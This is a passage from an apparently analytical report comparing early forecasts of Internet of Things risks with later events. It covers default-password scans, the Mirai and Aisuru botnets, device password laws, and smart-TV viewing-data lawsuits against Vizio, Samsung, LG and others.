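This strange arrangement arose because TA-SWISS had commissioned a study of health. *Our everyday life caught in a network of smart objects* (2003), TA-SWISS's summary for the general public, gives the study's opening questions, which concern the effect of radio waves on health, tiny electronic parts in rubbish, and energy demand, but not privacy or crime. Hilty and his colleagues included social risks because these might damage health indirectly. In such a study, a burglar taking control of the front door matters because worry makes the householder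 ill. This was a fair answer to TA-SWISS's question but a poor guide for a manufacturer, who might respond to "stress" by simplifying the menus and leaving the lock unchanged.

TA-SWISS repeated IBM's hope that within ten years a billion people might have a trillion networked objects, nearly fifty times the number in use at the end of 2025. Radiation, waste and electricity use all grow with the number of devices, so a figure that high would also have made them look more pressing.

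The Empa team put radiation at the top of its list of results, even though it called the risk highly uncertain. Sleep researchers in Zurich had found that pulsed mobile-phone signals altered people's brain waves, but nobody knew whether the change affected their health. Some experts thought pervasive computing might reduce exposure if devices switched to the weakest suitable network and people did not wear many more transmitters. The Empa team thought it very unlikely that both conditions would be met.

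The filter favoured radiation for two reasons. It gave points for harms that would be hard to reverse, and if someone discovered long-term damage in 20 or 30 years, replacing all the equipment would be practically impossible. It also gave points for conflict, and the team expected people who did not use the devices to resent the radiation from those who did, much as non-smokers resent smoke. This conflict could arise even if the radiation were harmless. The ranking therefore measured how troublesome a danger would be if it were real, and the team left the question of whether it was real to later studies.

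The comparison with smoking also shows that the assessors considered harm to bystanders. They expected non-users to be exposed to radiation and doubted that anyone could shield them from the effects grouped under stress. They did not apply the same thinking to their list of attacks, where it could have led them to see that one household's hijacked devices might harm another household.

Five years later, the same three researchers had changed their emphasis. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Framework for a Sustainable Information Society*, Som, Hilty and Köhler (2009) called the risks of future information technology "social risks for the most part" and argued that these might be as severe as the environmental and health risks to which governments usually applied the precautionary principle. They singled out privacy, security, complexity that nobody masters, unequal access, and people's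 growing dependence on systems they cannot check. They also warned of technological lock-in, where a whole society can no longer abandon a technology.

### Four stories about ordinary life going wrong

After publishing mostly attractive stories about ambient intelligence, the European Commission also funded unpleasant ones through a research project called SWAMI (Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence). The project began in February 2005 with partners in Germany, Finland, Belgium, Spain and Britain, according to *The potential dangers of Ambient Intelligence*, an article from CORDIS, the Commission's research information service. The partners looked for threats to privacy, identity, security and trust, and for a widening gap between people with and without access to the technology. *The dark side of ambient intelligence* (Wright, 2005), an early survey from the project, suggests that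 perhaps only a quarter of European research projects in the field gave these issues any attention.

Ahonen and colleagues (2008), in *Dark scenarios*, described how the team wrote its stories. They reviewed existing projects and scenarios, discussed threats with outside experts, and agreed on four outlines at a workshop of their own. Two checks followed. A "technology check" asked whether the devices in a story were probable, and a "reality check" asked whether the press had reported similar events. The team then analysed each story for its technologies, the motives of those involved and the state of the law, and took the results to a second expert workshop. The four stories cover very different ground:

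- A family loses control of its smart home, and its members run into trouble at work and in the park.
- A bus carrying elderly tourists crashes in Florence after a young hacker turns the traffic lights green in all directions.
- Employees of a company that trades in personal data steal its files in 2017, and the company keeps quiet about it.
- Guests on a breakfast television programme discuss profiling, unequal access to technology, a virus in a city's traffic system, and a rock concert from which organisers evacuated almost 50,000 people.

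In the first story, Paul Sebastiani, who usually works from home for a security company, is at a meeting when his wrist communicator reports an intruder in his family's house. His cameras show only a half-hour-old still picture, and his son Ricardo does not answer. Guards who go to the house find the curtains closed and the security systems blocked. The house no longer calls the police automatically, because such systems raised too many false alarms. Before Paul can leave, his boss tells him the police have asked for all the data the company holds on him, and his promotion will have to wait. An automatic profile has wrongly matched him to a criminal. Then he reads a message telling him to click on a link if he wants his house systems to work again. He is almost relieved, because blackmail means his children are probably safe.

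Ricardo is in fact in Paul's study, where a folded carpet has kept the door from locking. He fools an iris scanner with a printed picture of his father's eye, places a bet, downloads films and spends 200 euros of his father's money. His mother, Maruja, asks her shopping software for a funny present for a friend. The reply arrives during a business presentation, and she loses the client after accidentally displaying an advertisement for a sex product on the big screen. At lunchtime a gang in the park reads a radio tag in the blouse she has borrowed from her friend Claire, hacks the shop's customer database to find Claire's address, and breaks into the flat, assuming its owner is out. Claire is at home, and one of the burglars punches her in the face.

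Evidence from the reality check appears in the footnotes. The team cited a press report about a nun on a terrorist watch list to support the police's mistake about Paul. For the bus crash, it cited hackers who had manipulated real traffic lights, which had led the US government to outlaw possession of the transmitters they used. No footnote cites a real case for the ransom message. Ahonen and colleagues called digital blackmail "an existing crime in new clothes", and thought criminals might extort small sums from many households.

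The check therefore kept the stories close to events that journalists had already noticed, but where no report existed, the team took a familiar crime and gave it a new target. This is a sensible way to forecast extortion, which criminals practised long before computers. It works less well for harms that have no familiar model or that victims rarely take to a newspaper. A reality check based on court files or interviews with social workers would have given the writers different starting material.

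The team did recognise that members of a household could be a danger to one another. Its analysis of Ricardo's prank observed that people who know one another can also invade each other's privacy, which it called the "little brother" phenomenon. It also asked whether Paul and Maruja were entitled to monitor their children's digital movements, and whether Ricardo had a right to privacy at home. In the Florence story, a tourist uses a "friend-locator" to find a former colleague at Munich station, and catches him with a younger woman who is obviously not his wife. These episodes contain all the parts of authorised misuse, namely shared systems, legitimate access and a wish to know where somebody is. But the insider is a cheeky teenager, a worried parent or an accidental witness, and nobody uses the house or the locator to frighten or control a partner.

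The Florence story also has a victim whom no hacker harmed directly. Monika Klein, 84, survives the crash, but her health monitor is outdated because her insurer refused to pay for the latest model. The paramedics rely on data that her device cannot send, so they leave her on a bench by the road with internal bleeding, and she dies before she reaches hospital. The story shows precisely how harm can follow when a product falls behind the systems around it, and it partly blames people who have stopped making simple diagnoses themselves.

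Existing law offered these characters little help. European consumers had at least seven working days to withdraw from a purchase made at a distance, but the rule excluded online betting and services already supplied, which probably covered most of what Ricardo had bought. According to CORDIS, SWAMI recommended regulating the software behind ambient intelligence, making openness about data the default with some outright prohibitions, and consulting citizens while a technology was still in development. A later paper on the project's results, *Shining light on the dark side of ambient intelligence*, concludes that the many threats call for many safeguards. That is hard to dispute but too general to help a manufacturer with a limited budget decide where to begin. The Swiss team had at least attempted a rough ranking of its risks.

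### A question about national power

For the US National Intelligence Council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), SRI Consulting Business Intelligence narrowed 102 candidate technologies to the six most likely to strengthen or weaken the United States by 2025. One was the Internet of Things. The others were biofuels, clean coal, energy storage, service robots and research into ageing.

The analysts thought its future depended on how fast it developed and how far it spread. Combining the two gave them four scenarios:

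| | Limited to certain industries and uses | Widespread in everyday life |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast Burn | Ambient Interaction |
| Slow | Connected Niches | Slowly But Surely |

In "Fast Burn", the technology transforms a few areas, such as health care and industrial automation, and then loses momentum. In "Connected Niches", connected objects are used in workplaces and military operations but not in homes. In "Slowly But Surely", the technology reaches everyday life only around 2035, which gives businesses and governments time to adapt. In "Ambient Interaction", it spreads both quickly and widely, and brings the greatest benefits and the greatest dangers.

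A set of scenarios like this can hardly be wrong about adoption, because it covers every possible outcome. Its warnings are easier to check against later evidence. The analysts worried that the United States would come to depend on foreign factories for essential equipment, and that manufacturers could deliver everyday objects already containing malicious software. New vehicles, for example, might arrive in the country "contaminated". This forecast identified both a source and a route, and infected devices did later reach buyers straight from the factory. It also exposes a weakness in the earlier idea that a device should obey the first person to give it a key, which is safe only if nobody has tampered with the device before it is sold.

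The National Intelligence Council's contractors came close to forecasting that attackers would use hijacked everyday objects to harm strangers. They blamed e-mail viruses and "zombie" computers that sent spam on the failure of companies and governments to understand security, and thought the same failure could let criminals exploit connected everyday objects. A zombie computer belongs to a botnet, a large number of hijacked devices that an attacker controls together. The most important feature of this precedent is that the people who suffer from the spam are mostly strangers, but the contractors did not spell that out. They wrote that malicious software would make everyday objects fail or spy, both of which hurt the owner.

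This may be partly because of how the analysts pictured the technology. They listed food packages first among the everyday things that might be connected by 2025, followed by furniture and paper documents. In "Ambient Interaction", shoppers use their phones to read radio tags on individual packages and find out where food came from, and by 2017 customers normally walk through the checkout without stopping. A tag on a milk carton can reveal what someone has bought, but unlike a connected television, it is far too simple to help overwhelm a website with traffic.

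The choice of client also affected what the analysts treated as at risk. They considered supply lines, the armed forces, public order and the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. People at home appear chiefly as enthusiastic customers. One exception is the authorised misuse in "Connected Niches", where some hospitals and long-term care homes save money by replacing attention to patients with surveillance and restrictions on their movement.

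### Experts and a regulator

By 2014 connected thermostats and cameras were on sale, so forecasters had some real products to draw on. *The Internet of Things Will Thrive by 2025* (Anderson and Rainie, 2014) reports a canvass by the Pew Research Center and Elon University. In it, 1,606 experts answered whether the Internet of Things would have widespread and beneficial effects on the public's everyday lives by 2025. About 83 per cent said yes and 17 per cent said no.

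The figure is less informative than it seems. The organisers did not draw a random sample, so the percentages describe only the people who replied. The question also combined two claims, so a respondent who expected the technology to be everywhere and do harm had to give the same answer as one who expected it to fail to catch on. The written explanations are more useful. The most prominent concerns were about privacy and people's ability to control their own lives once companies and governments could profile everyday activity. Some respondents expected complicated systems to break in ways that nobody would know how to repair, and others thought people who were not connected, or did not want to be, would lose out.

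Among 1,606 people writing freely, someone will have mentioned almost any danger, so the fair test of foresight is which common themes the organisers identified. A manufacturer reading the results would have seen those first. Even these themes are broad, since "loss of privacy" could mean being watched by an advertiser, a government or someone in the next room.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers against unfair and deceptive business practices, was much more concrete. Its staff held a public workshop in November 2013 and published their conclusions in January 2015 as *Internet of Things: Privacy and Security in a Connected World*. The report covered only products that consumers buy or use. One participant said that fewer than 10,000 households using a single company's home-automation product could generate 150 million separate pieces of data a day. The staff feared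 that companies might use such data to make decisions about credit, insurance and employment.

The staff divided the security risks by what an intruder could do: steal personal information, endanger someone physically (for instance by changing the settings of an insulin pump), or use a compromised device to attack other systems. They explained that denial-of-service attacks grow stronger as the attacker controls more devices, so the spread of connected products would make large attacks easier to mount. Their account included a household product, a way of misusing it, and a victim who might never have bought one, which the Swiss list of attacks and the intelligence analysts' remark about zombies had lacked. But it came only when such products were already on sale.

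The FTC's staff also saw why the market might not solve the problem. Some companies entering the business had little experience of security, and many devices were so cheap as to be practically disposable. Flaws found after the sale might be difficult or impossible to patch. The staff advised companies to build in security from the start, test products before launch, restrict access, and monitor devices and patch known flaws for as long as feasible. They also said companies should be honest with customers about plans to stop providing updates. The staff wanted companies to collect less data, keep it for a shorter time, and offer customers a choice about uses they would not expect.

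This advice focuses on informing the customer. A notice on the box can help a buyer decide whether to accept five years of updates, but it doesn't help a stranger whose website a hijacked camera attacks, or a visitor whom the camera records. The useful measures for them were making devices harder to hijack and limiting what they collected, whatever the buyer had agreed to.

The staff considered a law on the Internet of Things premature for such a young industry and did not ask Congress for one. They repeated the FTC's existing requests for general laws on data security and privacy, and otherwise relied on enforcement, education and self-regulation. The commissioners voted four to one to publish. The dissenter, Joshua Wright, objected that the staff had recommended practices to a whole industry based on a workshop and public comments, without weighing the costs against the benefits.

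## Internet measurements of insecure devices and botnets

In January 2015, the FTC's staff warned that attackers could use household products to attack strangers. Researchers had already been counting products that could be used this way for more than five years, by trying to log in to devices all over the internet.

### Two scans for factory passwords

Manufacturers often give every unit of a product the same username and password and print them in the manual. If the owner never changes them, anyone who can reach the login page can take over the device. In 2010 Cui and Stolfo, in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices*, published the first worldwide count of such devices. The two Columbia University researchers imagined the least skilled attacker possible, someone with a free scanning program and a list of well-known passwords who could not exploit a single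 software flaw. Their own scanner worked in three stages:

1. It looked for addresses that accepted connections by web page or by Telnet, an old way of typing commands on a distant machine.
2. It compared each machine's greeting with a list of signatures to identify the make and model.
3. It tried the factory password for that model, noted whether the login worked, and disconnected. It never guessed at other passwords.

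The scan covered 3.2 billion addresses and 73 types of device. Of the 3.9 million devices it recognised, 540,435, or about 14 per cent, accepted the factory password. The rate depended heavily on the kind of device:

| Kind of device | Number found | Share accepting the factory password |
|---|---|---|
| Business network equipment | 1,689,245 | 2% |
| Equipment issued by service providers | 1,362,347 | 27% |
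| Home networking | 445,147 | 8% |
| Printers and other office appliances | 132,991 | 41% |
| Video conferencing | 43,349 | 55% |
| Cameras and surveillance | 5,080 | 40% |

Engineers who ran company networks had mostly changed the passwords on their routers, but offices were far less likely to have changed them on printers and conference units, which people may not think of as computers. Boxes issued by service providers made up 68 per cent of the vulnerable devices. More than 300,000 vulnerable devices were on the networks of two internet providers in Asia, so a handful of companies could have fixed most of the problem.

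The scan also contradicted the common belief that embedded machines were too varied to control in bulk. Three device types accounted for over 55 per cent of the vulnerable population, and an attacker could command all three through similar Telnet menus. Cui and Stolfo described roughly 300,000 machines as ready for use in denial-of-service attacks. Stolfo had been blunter in 2009, when the Benton Institute's *Scan of Internet Uncovers Thousands of Vulnerable Embedded Devices* quoted him: "These devices will be owned and used by bot herders and other miscreants."

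Four months later, Cui and Stolfo rechecked 102,896 of the vulnerable devices. They could still reach 54,429, and 96.75 per cent of those still accepted the factory password. Network operators who noticed the scan started 36 e-mail conversations with the team, but none came from an internet provider or from anyone in Asia, where about 80 per cent of the vulnerable devices were. In a follow-up paper, *Reflections on the Engineering and Operation of a Large-Scale Embedded Device Vulnerability Scanner*, Cui and Stolfo raised their count of vulnerable devices to more than 1.1 million.

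The anonymous report *Internet Census 2012* describes a project that began with a joke about trying the username "root" and the password "root" on random addresses. A sample suggested that there were at least 100,000 open devices among about 3.6 billion addresses, or one in 36,000. A device that checks ten addresses a second can check 36,000 in an hour, so one hijacked device would find another within an hour. The number of hijacked devices would then double every hour, and the program would reach all 100,000 in 16 or 17 hours.

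The estimate was low. The programmers identified about 1.2 million unprotected devices, mostly home routers and set-top boxes, and ran their own software on about 420,000 of them without asking the owners. They called this network the Carna botnet and used it to map the internet. Their program ran at the lowest priority, disappeared when the device restarted, and left a note with a contact address. On one of the first machines, they found a rival program, Aidra, which contained code for flooding websites with traffic. They believed Aidra had taken over somewhat more than 50,000 devices by the end of their first day of full deployment. To keep it out of the machines they reached first, they blocked the login on those machines.

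The danger was already real. Cui and Stolfo mention an even earlier botnet of home routers, psyb0t, from 2008. The US government responded with advice in CISA's *Risks of Default Passwords on the Internet*, an alert whose number dates it to 2013. It advised readers to change manufacturers' passwords and restrict access to critical systems, which left the work to whoever ran the device.

### How Mirai spread

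Mirai, the program that made such botnets famous, appeared on 1 August 2016. Within two months its operators had used it for some of the largest denial-of-service attacks on record. The fullest account came a year later from Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, who worked at several universities and internet companies. Mirai spread in a simple cycle:

1. An infected device sends connection requests to random addresses, looking for machines that accept Telnet.
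2. When one answers, the device tries ten username and password pairs from a list of 62.
3. If a pair works, the device reports the address and the login to a server run by the attackers.
4. A separate program logs in, checks what kind of system it has reached, and installs the matching version of Mirai.
5. The new bot deletes the installation file, shuts out competing malware, and starts scanning for more victims while it waits for orders.

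No single vantage point shows a whole botnet, so the researchers combined several. Their main instrument was an observatory of 4.7 million internet addresses with no machines behind them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact such an address, so the traffic there comes largely from scanners. The researchers identified Mirai's connection requests by their sequence numbers, which are normally random but which Mirai's code, as a shortcut, set equal to the address it was contacting. Ordinary traffic would match by chance about once in 4.3 billion packets, or about 86 times in the seven months of recordings, but the observatory recorded 116.2 billion matches.

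These came from 55.4 million addresses, but home connections change address often, so counting addresses would have exaggerated the botnet's size almost a hundredfold. The researchers instead counted the machines scanning at the start of each hour.

The researchers also set up machines that posed as badly protected devices, and together with other collections this gave them 1,028 samples of the malware. The internet company Akamai ran a program that pretended to be an infected device, so the attackers' servers sent it their orders. Over five months it collected 64,000 orders, which the researchers reduced to 15,194 separate attacks by merging repeats. They also used victims' logs as a check. In two samples from attacks on Krebs on Security, the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, about 96 per cent of the attacking addresses matched machines that the observatory had seen scanning.

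Ten guesses from a list of 62 may seem a feeble way to break in. Suppose that the program draws ten different pairs at random, with every pair equally likely, and that a camera still has one of the 62 listed logins. One visit succeeds with probability 10/62, or 16 per cent, and fails with probability 52/62. Since each visit makes a fresh draw, the chance of at least one success in *n* visits is

1 − (52/62)^*n*

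which comes to about 51 per cent after four visits and 83 per cent after ten.

Dividing 116.2 billion probes by 4.7 million addresses gives about 24,700 probes per address in seven months, or more than a hundred a day. Some of these tested for weaknesses other than passwords, but even at a tenth of that rate a camera would have received ten visits within a day. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but at that rate a camera with the same password would probably have been infected again within a day.

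Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. This is close to the Carna programmers' estimate, four years earlier, that infecting 100,000 devices would take 16.5 hours. The number of infected devices then stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for weeks. At the end of September someone published the source code, and competing operators began to run their own versions. One version exploited a flaw in the remote management of home routers, and the total briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November. By late February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000.

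The researchers could identify the make or type of device in only about a third of the responses they examined. Most of these devices were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. A few manufacturers, led by the camera maker Dahua and including Huawei, ZTE and Cisco, accounted for many of them. Some of the listed passwords, such as "888888" for a Dahua recorder, point to a particular product.

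The 2010 scan identified the weakness that Mirai later exploited, factory passwords, but found it mostly in other regions and other kinds of device. Factory passwords then worked on only 0.37 per cent of the South American devices that Cui and Stolfo recognised, or about 1,500 machines. On 21 September 2016, Brazil and Colombia together had more than 95,000 devices infected with Mirai. Cameras were also rare in the 2010 results, with 5,080 in the whole scan. Part of the gap may come from which 73 device types Cui and Stolfo chose to test, but people also bought a great many cameras and recorders in those six years. A camera manufacturer reading the 2010 figures could reasonably have concluded that the problem lay with internet providers in Asia.

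### Costs that fell on strangers

The 15,194 attacks hit 5,046 targets. Excluding attacks on whole blocks of addresses, half of the targets were in the United States, which was not among the ten countries with the most infected devices. Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company, suffered the most attacks, 616, followed by a Brazilian company that ran Minecraft game servers. The operators also attacked a Russian cooking blog, an Italian politician's website, two Chinese dissident sites, and one another. Antonakakis and colleagues thought this mix of targets looked like the work of "booter" services, which attack whomever a paying customer names.

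Mirai's best-known attack hit people the attackers probably had no interest in. On 21 October 2016 it flooded the servers of Dyn, a company that ran part of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. People had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. The orders that Akamai's impostor collected suggest that the attackers wanted to knock out online games, because the servers they hit at Dyn handled addresses for Sony's PlayStation network. The machines used in the attack belonged to yet other people, many of them in South America and South-East Asia.

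Owners had little reason to notice that their devices were infected. Most bots scanned at less than 250 bytes a second, and a camera can keep recording while it attacks someone else. Preventing the attack costs the manufacturer money, and the buyer gets very little of the benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that giving each camera its own password adds 50 cents to its price, and that 100,000 unprotected cameras are enough for an attack that costs an online shop $30,000. Protecting all of them would cost $50,000, so preventing two attacks would justify the expense. But each buyer would pay 50 cents to protect a shop he may never have heard of, and his camera alone makes no difference. The manufacturer who adds the password has a more expensive product that works no better for its owner. The shop would be willing to pay, but it has no dealings with the manufacturer or the buyer and can't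 tell in advance whose cameras will attack it.

An outage in Germany supports this reasoning. The router variant of Mirai spread in November 2016 and cut off service to Deutsche Telekom customers. The company patched its routers soon afterwards, and infections across Europe fell back within two weeks. The people who lost service were paying customers of the company that could fix the fault. Deutsche Telekom could also act quickly partly because it had an automatic update system, which many makers of cheap cameras lacked.

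Colombia fits the argument less well. The number of bots in Telefónica's network there fell by more than 38,000, or 98.5 per cent, between September and February. This suggests that the operator acted against them even though most of the victims were abroad. The researchers don't know what it did or why. Network operators have to carry the attack traffic and deal with complaints about it, so they may have a stronger motive to act than the devices' owners or makers.

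### The forecasts compared with Mirai

The forecasts in the sample predicted the devices' weakness well but were poor at predicting who would be harmed. Stajano and Anderson's rule that a device should obey only its owner would have blocked Mirai's logins. But they, the Swiss team and the American intelligence analysts all pictured attacks that hurt the device's owner or the people relying on it. The passengers in SWAMI's bus crash are bystanders, but the hacker hurts them through the traffic lights he has broken into, so a city that secured its lights for its own sake would have protected them too.

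The remaining warning, from the FTC's staff, came about twenty months before Mirai. Attackers had by then been building botnets from home routers for at least six years, so it was too late to count as a forecast. The harm therefore counts as partly foreseen. Cui and Stolfo described it more exactly than anyone in the sample, but their 2010 research paper was too late for one half of the sample and the wrong kind of document for the other. They were also extending a trend that psyb0t had begun.

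The sixth question is whether anyone acted, and large manufacturers clearly did not. In 2016 they were still selling devices with shared passwords, after researchers had published work that counted these devices and identified the attack. More accurate forecasts would probably not have helped much, because they would not have given manufacturers an incentive to act.

### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

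Botnets of household devices have since grown much larger. Aisuru emerged in late 2024 and was breaking records by the middle of 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Cloudflare (2025), a company that shields websites from botnet attacks, estimated that Aisuru controlled between one and four million machines and measured one of its attacks at a peak of 29.7 terabits per second. An attack in the last quarter of 2025 raised the record to 31.4 terabits per second, and PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026) attributes it to Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf. Mirai's 2016 attack on Krebs peaked at 623 gigabits per second, about one-fiftieth of the new record.

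Kimwolf, which appeared in October 2025, could reach devices that Mirai could not. A home router normally blocks connections that nobody inside requested, so scanners on the internet cannot find a camera behind it. Kimwolf got around this through residential proxies, services that rent out the internet connections of ordinary homes. Customers' traffic passes through a device in someone's house and seems to come from there, which helps them break into other people's accounts, fake clicks on advertisements or copy websites in bulk. A flaw in many of these services let Kimwolf's operators go through the rented device to infect others on the same home network. Kimwolf spread very quickly to millions of television boxes. The security firm Synthient published the flaw on 2 January 2026, and dozens of proxy companies then fixed it, which broke Kimwolf into smaller pieces. Other botnets soon copied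 the method.

Many of the rented connections belong to people who bought a television box that was infected from the start. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reports on XCPE, a network that Google and its partners took down in November. Google concluded that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had deliberately put malware on its Android television boxes and sold access to criminals. The boxes fetched the malware when their owners first switched them on, which let Videostrong get past Google's compatibility and security tests. Google expected the takedown to cut the operators off from at least 10 million more compromised devices. Investigators also found the malware in karaoke machines and equipment for remote medical care. BadBox 2.0, which security firms exposed in 2025, had also relied on television boxes infected before they reached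 buyers.

These boxes fit well with the intelligence analysts' 2008 warning about everyday objects arriving with malicious software inside. Their makers have worse incentives than the makers of the cameras in Mirai. A careless camera maker saved a little money by leaving a password unchanged, whereas Videostrong, if Google is right, was paid for every infection it could sell. The owners are also worse off, because strangers commit fraud from their internet addresses and may reach other devices in their homes. Some people choose these boxes because influencers praise them as a cheap way to watch pirated television, so the low price may be part of the scheme.

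Renting out internet connections has become a business, and parts of it look respectable. In July 2026 the FBI and its partners seized hundreds of internet domains linked to NetNut, a proxy company with a publicly traded owner, and said that NetNut had run Popa, a botnet of television boxes. The operators of another network sell the bandwidth of hijacked boxes through legitimate sharing apps, and researchers estimate that the network has more than 100,000 active devices a day, according to The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash via Legitimate Bandwidth-Sharing Apps* (2026).

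In the largest police operation, on 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Court documents allege that the botnets issued more than 316,000 attack commands, nearly two-thirds of them from Aisuru. The operators sold access to other criminals, some of whom demanded money from their victims. Some victims reported tens of thousands of dollars in losses and repair costs. One of the two main suspects whom Krebs's sources described was 15 years old.

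It is hard to tell how much the operation achieved. Cloudflare's counts of attacks above one terabit per second run as follows:

| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks above one terabit per second |
|---|---|
| January to March | about 130 |
| April to June | 805 |
| July to September | 251 |

Cloudflare (2026) suggests in its third-quarter report that the fall in giant attacks from 805 to 251 may reflect the police action. But the police acted at the end of the first quarter, and the number of giant attacks rose sixfold straight afterwards. A change in attack methods may also explain the fall. Cloudflare (2026) found in its report on the first half of the year that attackers were moving from botnet floods to reflection, in which they send small requests under the victim's address to public servers, which send much larger replies to the victim. One popular variety of reflection then almost disappeared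 in the third quarter. If many of the giant attacks in the spring were of this kind, the police action explains less of the fall.

Smaller attacks became more common. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million attacks at the network level in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year before, and 98 per cent of them stayed below one gigabit per second, which is still enough to overwhelm an ordinary website. It attributed 46.5 per cent of all the attack traffic it blocked at this level that quarter to Mirai-type malware, ten years after Mirai first appeared. *'Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control'* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the German firm Link11 counted 42 per cent fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of the year, but at record intensity. Both companies sell protection and mainly see attacks on their own customers, so neither company's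 figures describe the whole internet.

### Password laws and their limits

A market in which neither buyer nor seller bears the cost is a textbook case for regulation, and lawmakers did eventually act on passwords:

| Law | What it requires of manufacturers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 327 (2018) | Reasonable security. For a device that accepts logins from outside the home network, a different password on each unit or a forced change at first use is enough | 1 January 2020 |
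| United Kingdom, Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act (2022) | No shared default passwords, a contact for people who find flaws, and a published minimum period of security updates | 29 April 2024 |
| European Union, Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Secure default settings, handling of flaws throughout a support period, and reports to authorities when attackers exploit a flaw | Reporting from 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |

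The first of these laws took effect more than nine years after Cui and Stolfo published their count. Each law puts the duty on the manufacturer, whereas the 2013 alert had put it on the user. Manufacturers should bear it because users don't feel the harm. However, victims of an attack can't sue under California's law, which only public lawyers such as the state's attorney general can enforce.

The botnet counts can't show how well the laws work. Aisuru grew to millions of machines after the Californian and British rules had come into force, but it might have grown faster without them. A fair test would compare the share of devices with shared passwords among models sold before and after each law, in countries with and without one. One reason to expect a slow effect is that the laws apply to new products, and the 2010 scan showed that people rarely change the settings on old ones. Another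 is that Mirai was strongest in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, which none of the three laws covers. Buyers there benefit only if manufacturers find it cheaper to make one secure model worldwide than to keep making an insecure one for countries without such laws.

In 2017 Antonakakis and colleagues called random default passwords a first step and expected future botnets to exploit software flaws, as the router variant had already begun to do. They recommended that devices refuse outside connections unless the owner allows them, and that manufacturers deliver updates automatically. The British law requires a company only to say how long it will provide updates, so a company may lawfully choose a short period. The Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring manufacturers to deal with flaws during the support period, but its main duties don't yet apply.

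A rule about passwords also does nothing about a television box whose maker installed the malware on purpose. Google remedied the XCPE case by ending its relationship with Videostrong, going to court to take down the botnet's servers, and closing the gap that had let the malware in at first start-up. Google could do this because it controls the terms under which manufacturers may use its version of Android.

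## Surveillance in the records of regulators, courts and reporters

Writers throughout the forecast sample feared surveillance, from Weiser, who remarked on totalitarianism, to the FTC's staff, who thought household data might affect people's credit and insurance. A fear that broad was almost certain to come true in some form. It is harder to predict who will watch, with what equipment and for what reason, and forecasts that get those details right are much more useful. The best evidence comes from cases that American regulators and state attorneys general have brought against named companies. Most of these cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the authorities' allegations.

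### Televisions that report what is on the screen

Many televisions contain automatic content recognition (ACR), software that samples the picture or sound and matches it against a library of known programmes and advertisements. In the first large case, the manufacturer Vizio settled with the FTC and New Jersey's attorney general in February 2017. Vizio had sold more than 11 million connected televisions since 2010. It began tracking viewers in 2014 and also installed the software remotely on older sets. A television that kept no record of viewing when a family bought it could therefore start keeping one a few years later, the kind of control after the sale that Zittrain had described in 2008.

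The software in Vizio's televisions sampled a selection of pixels every second to recognise whatever was on the screen, including DVDs and cable channels. Vizio collected up to 100 billion data points a day this way and sold the viewing histories to advertisers and others. It also gave data companies the televisions' IP addresses, which they matched to households. Its contracts forbade buyers to identify anyone by name but allowed them to add sex, age, income, marital status, education and home ownership to the data. The setting for all this was called "Smart Interactivity", and Vizio said it would bring programme offers and suggestions, but it brought none.

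Vizio paid $2.2 million, or about 20 cents for each television. It also had to delete most of the data and get viewers' express consent in future. When owners asked why they received nothing, an FTC employee replied that the cheques would have been too small to justify printing and posting. The FTC described no viewer who had lost money, so the harm was the loss of privacy.

The business grew after the settlement. Texas later alleged that by 2021 Vizio was earning more profit from selling ACR data to advertisers than from selling televisions, according to The Record's *Texas sues 5 smart TV manufacturers over data collection practices*. *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* (Wood, 2026) reports that Vizio's devices made a gross loss and that its advertising and services made all of the gross profit. Those services can include home-screen advertisements and app sales as well as viewing data,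 so data alone may not account for the profit.

In December 2025 Texas sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL over the same technology. The state said nearly 20 million Texans live in affected households, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025). The state alleged that the sets can capture pictures from a doorbell camera or a laptop connected by cable, and can store data while offline and send it later.

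Texas lost most of the first rulings. Bloomberg Law's *LG, TCL Get Early Wins in Paxton's Illegal TV Spying Litigation* (2025) reports that judges refused to order LG and TCL to stop collecting data immediately. Texas withdrew its first claims against LG four days later. A court issued a restraining order against Samsung on 5 January 2026 and lifted it the next day, according to CyberInsider's *Samsung to update smart TV data practices following Texas lawsuit* (2026). Samsung, which denies spying on anyone, settled in February and agreed to collect ACR data only with informed consent, given through a clear consent screen. LG settled in May.

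Accounts of LG's settlement differ on whether LG must get consent before it collects any data. Bloomberg Law's *LG Changes Data Collection Consent to End Texas TV Spy Suit* (2026) reports that it must. National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026) describes a pop-up notice and a simple way to opt out, which would leave tracking on for anyone who ignored the notice. Neither TV maker has to stop using ACR.

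The cases against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still pending in May. On 25 November 2026 Nebraska also sued TCL. Its attorney general alleged that TCL's sets record sound and picture every 500 milliseconds in tens of thousands of Nebraskan homes, and that income from the data lets TCL undercut its competitors, according to KVSH's *Attorney General Hilgers Files Suit Against TCL For Illegally Spying On Nebraskans* (2026). He also warned that Chinese law could require TCL to give data to the Chinese government, but he cited no case in which TCL had done so.

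### From a hard brake to a higher premium

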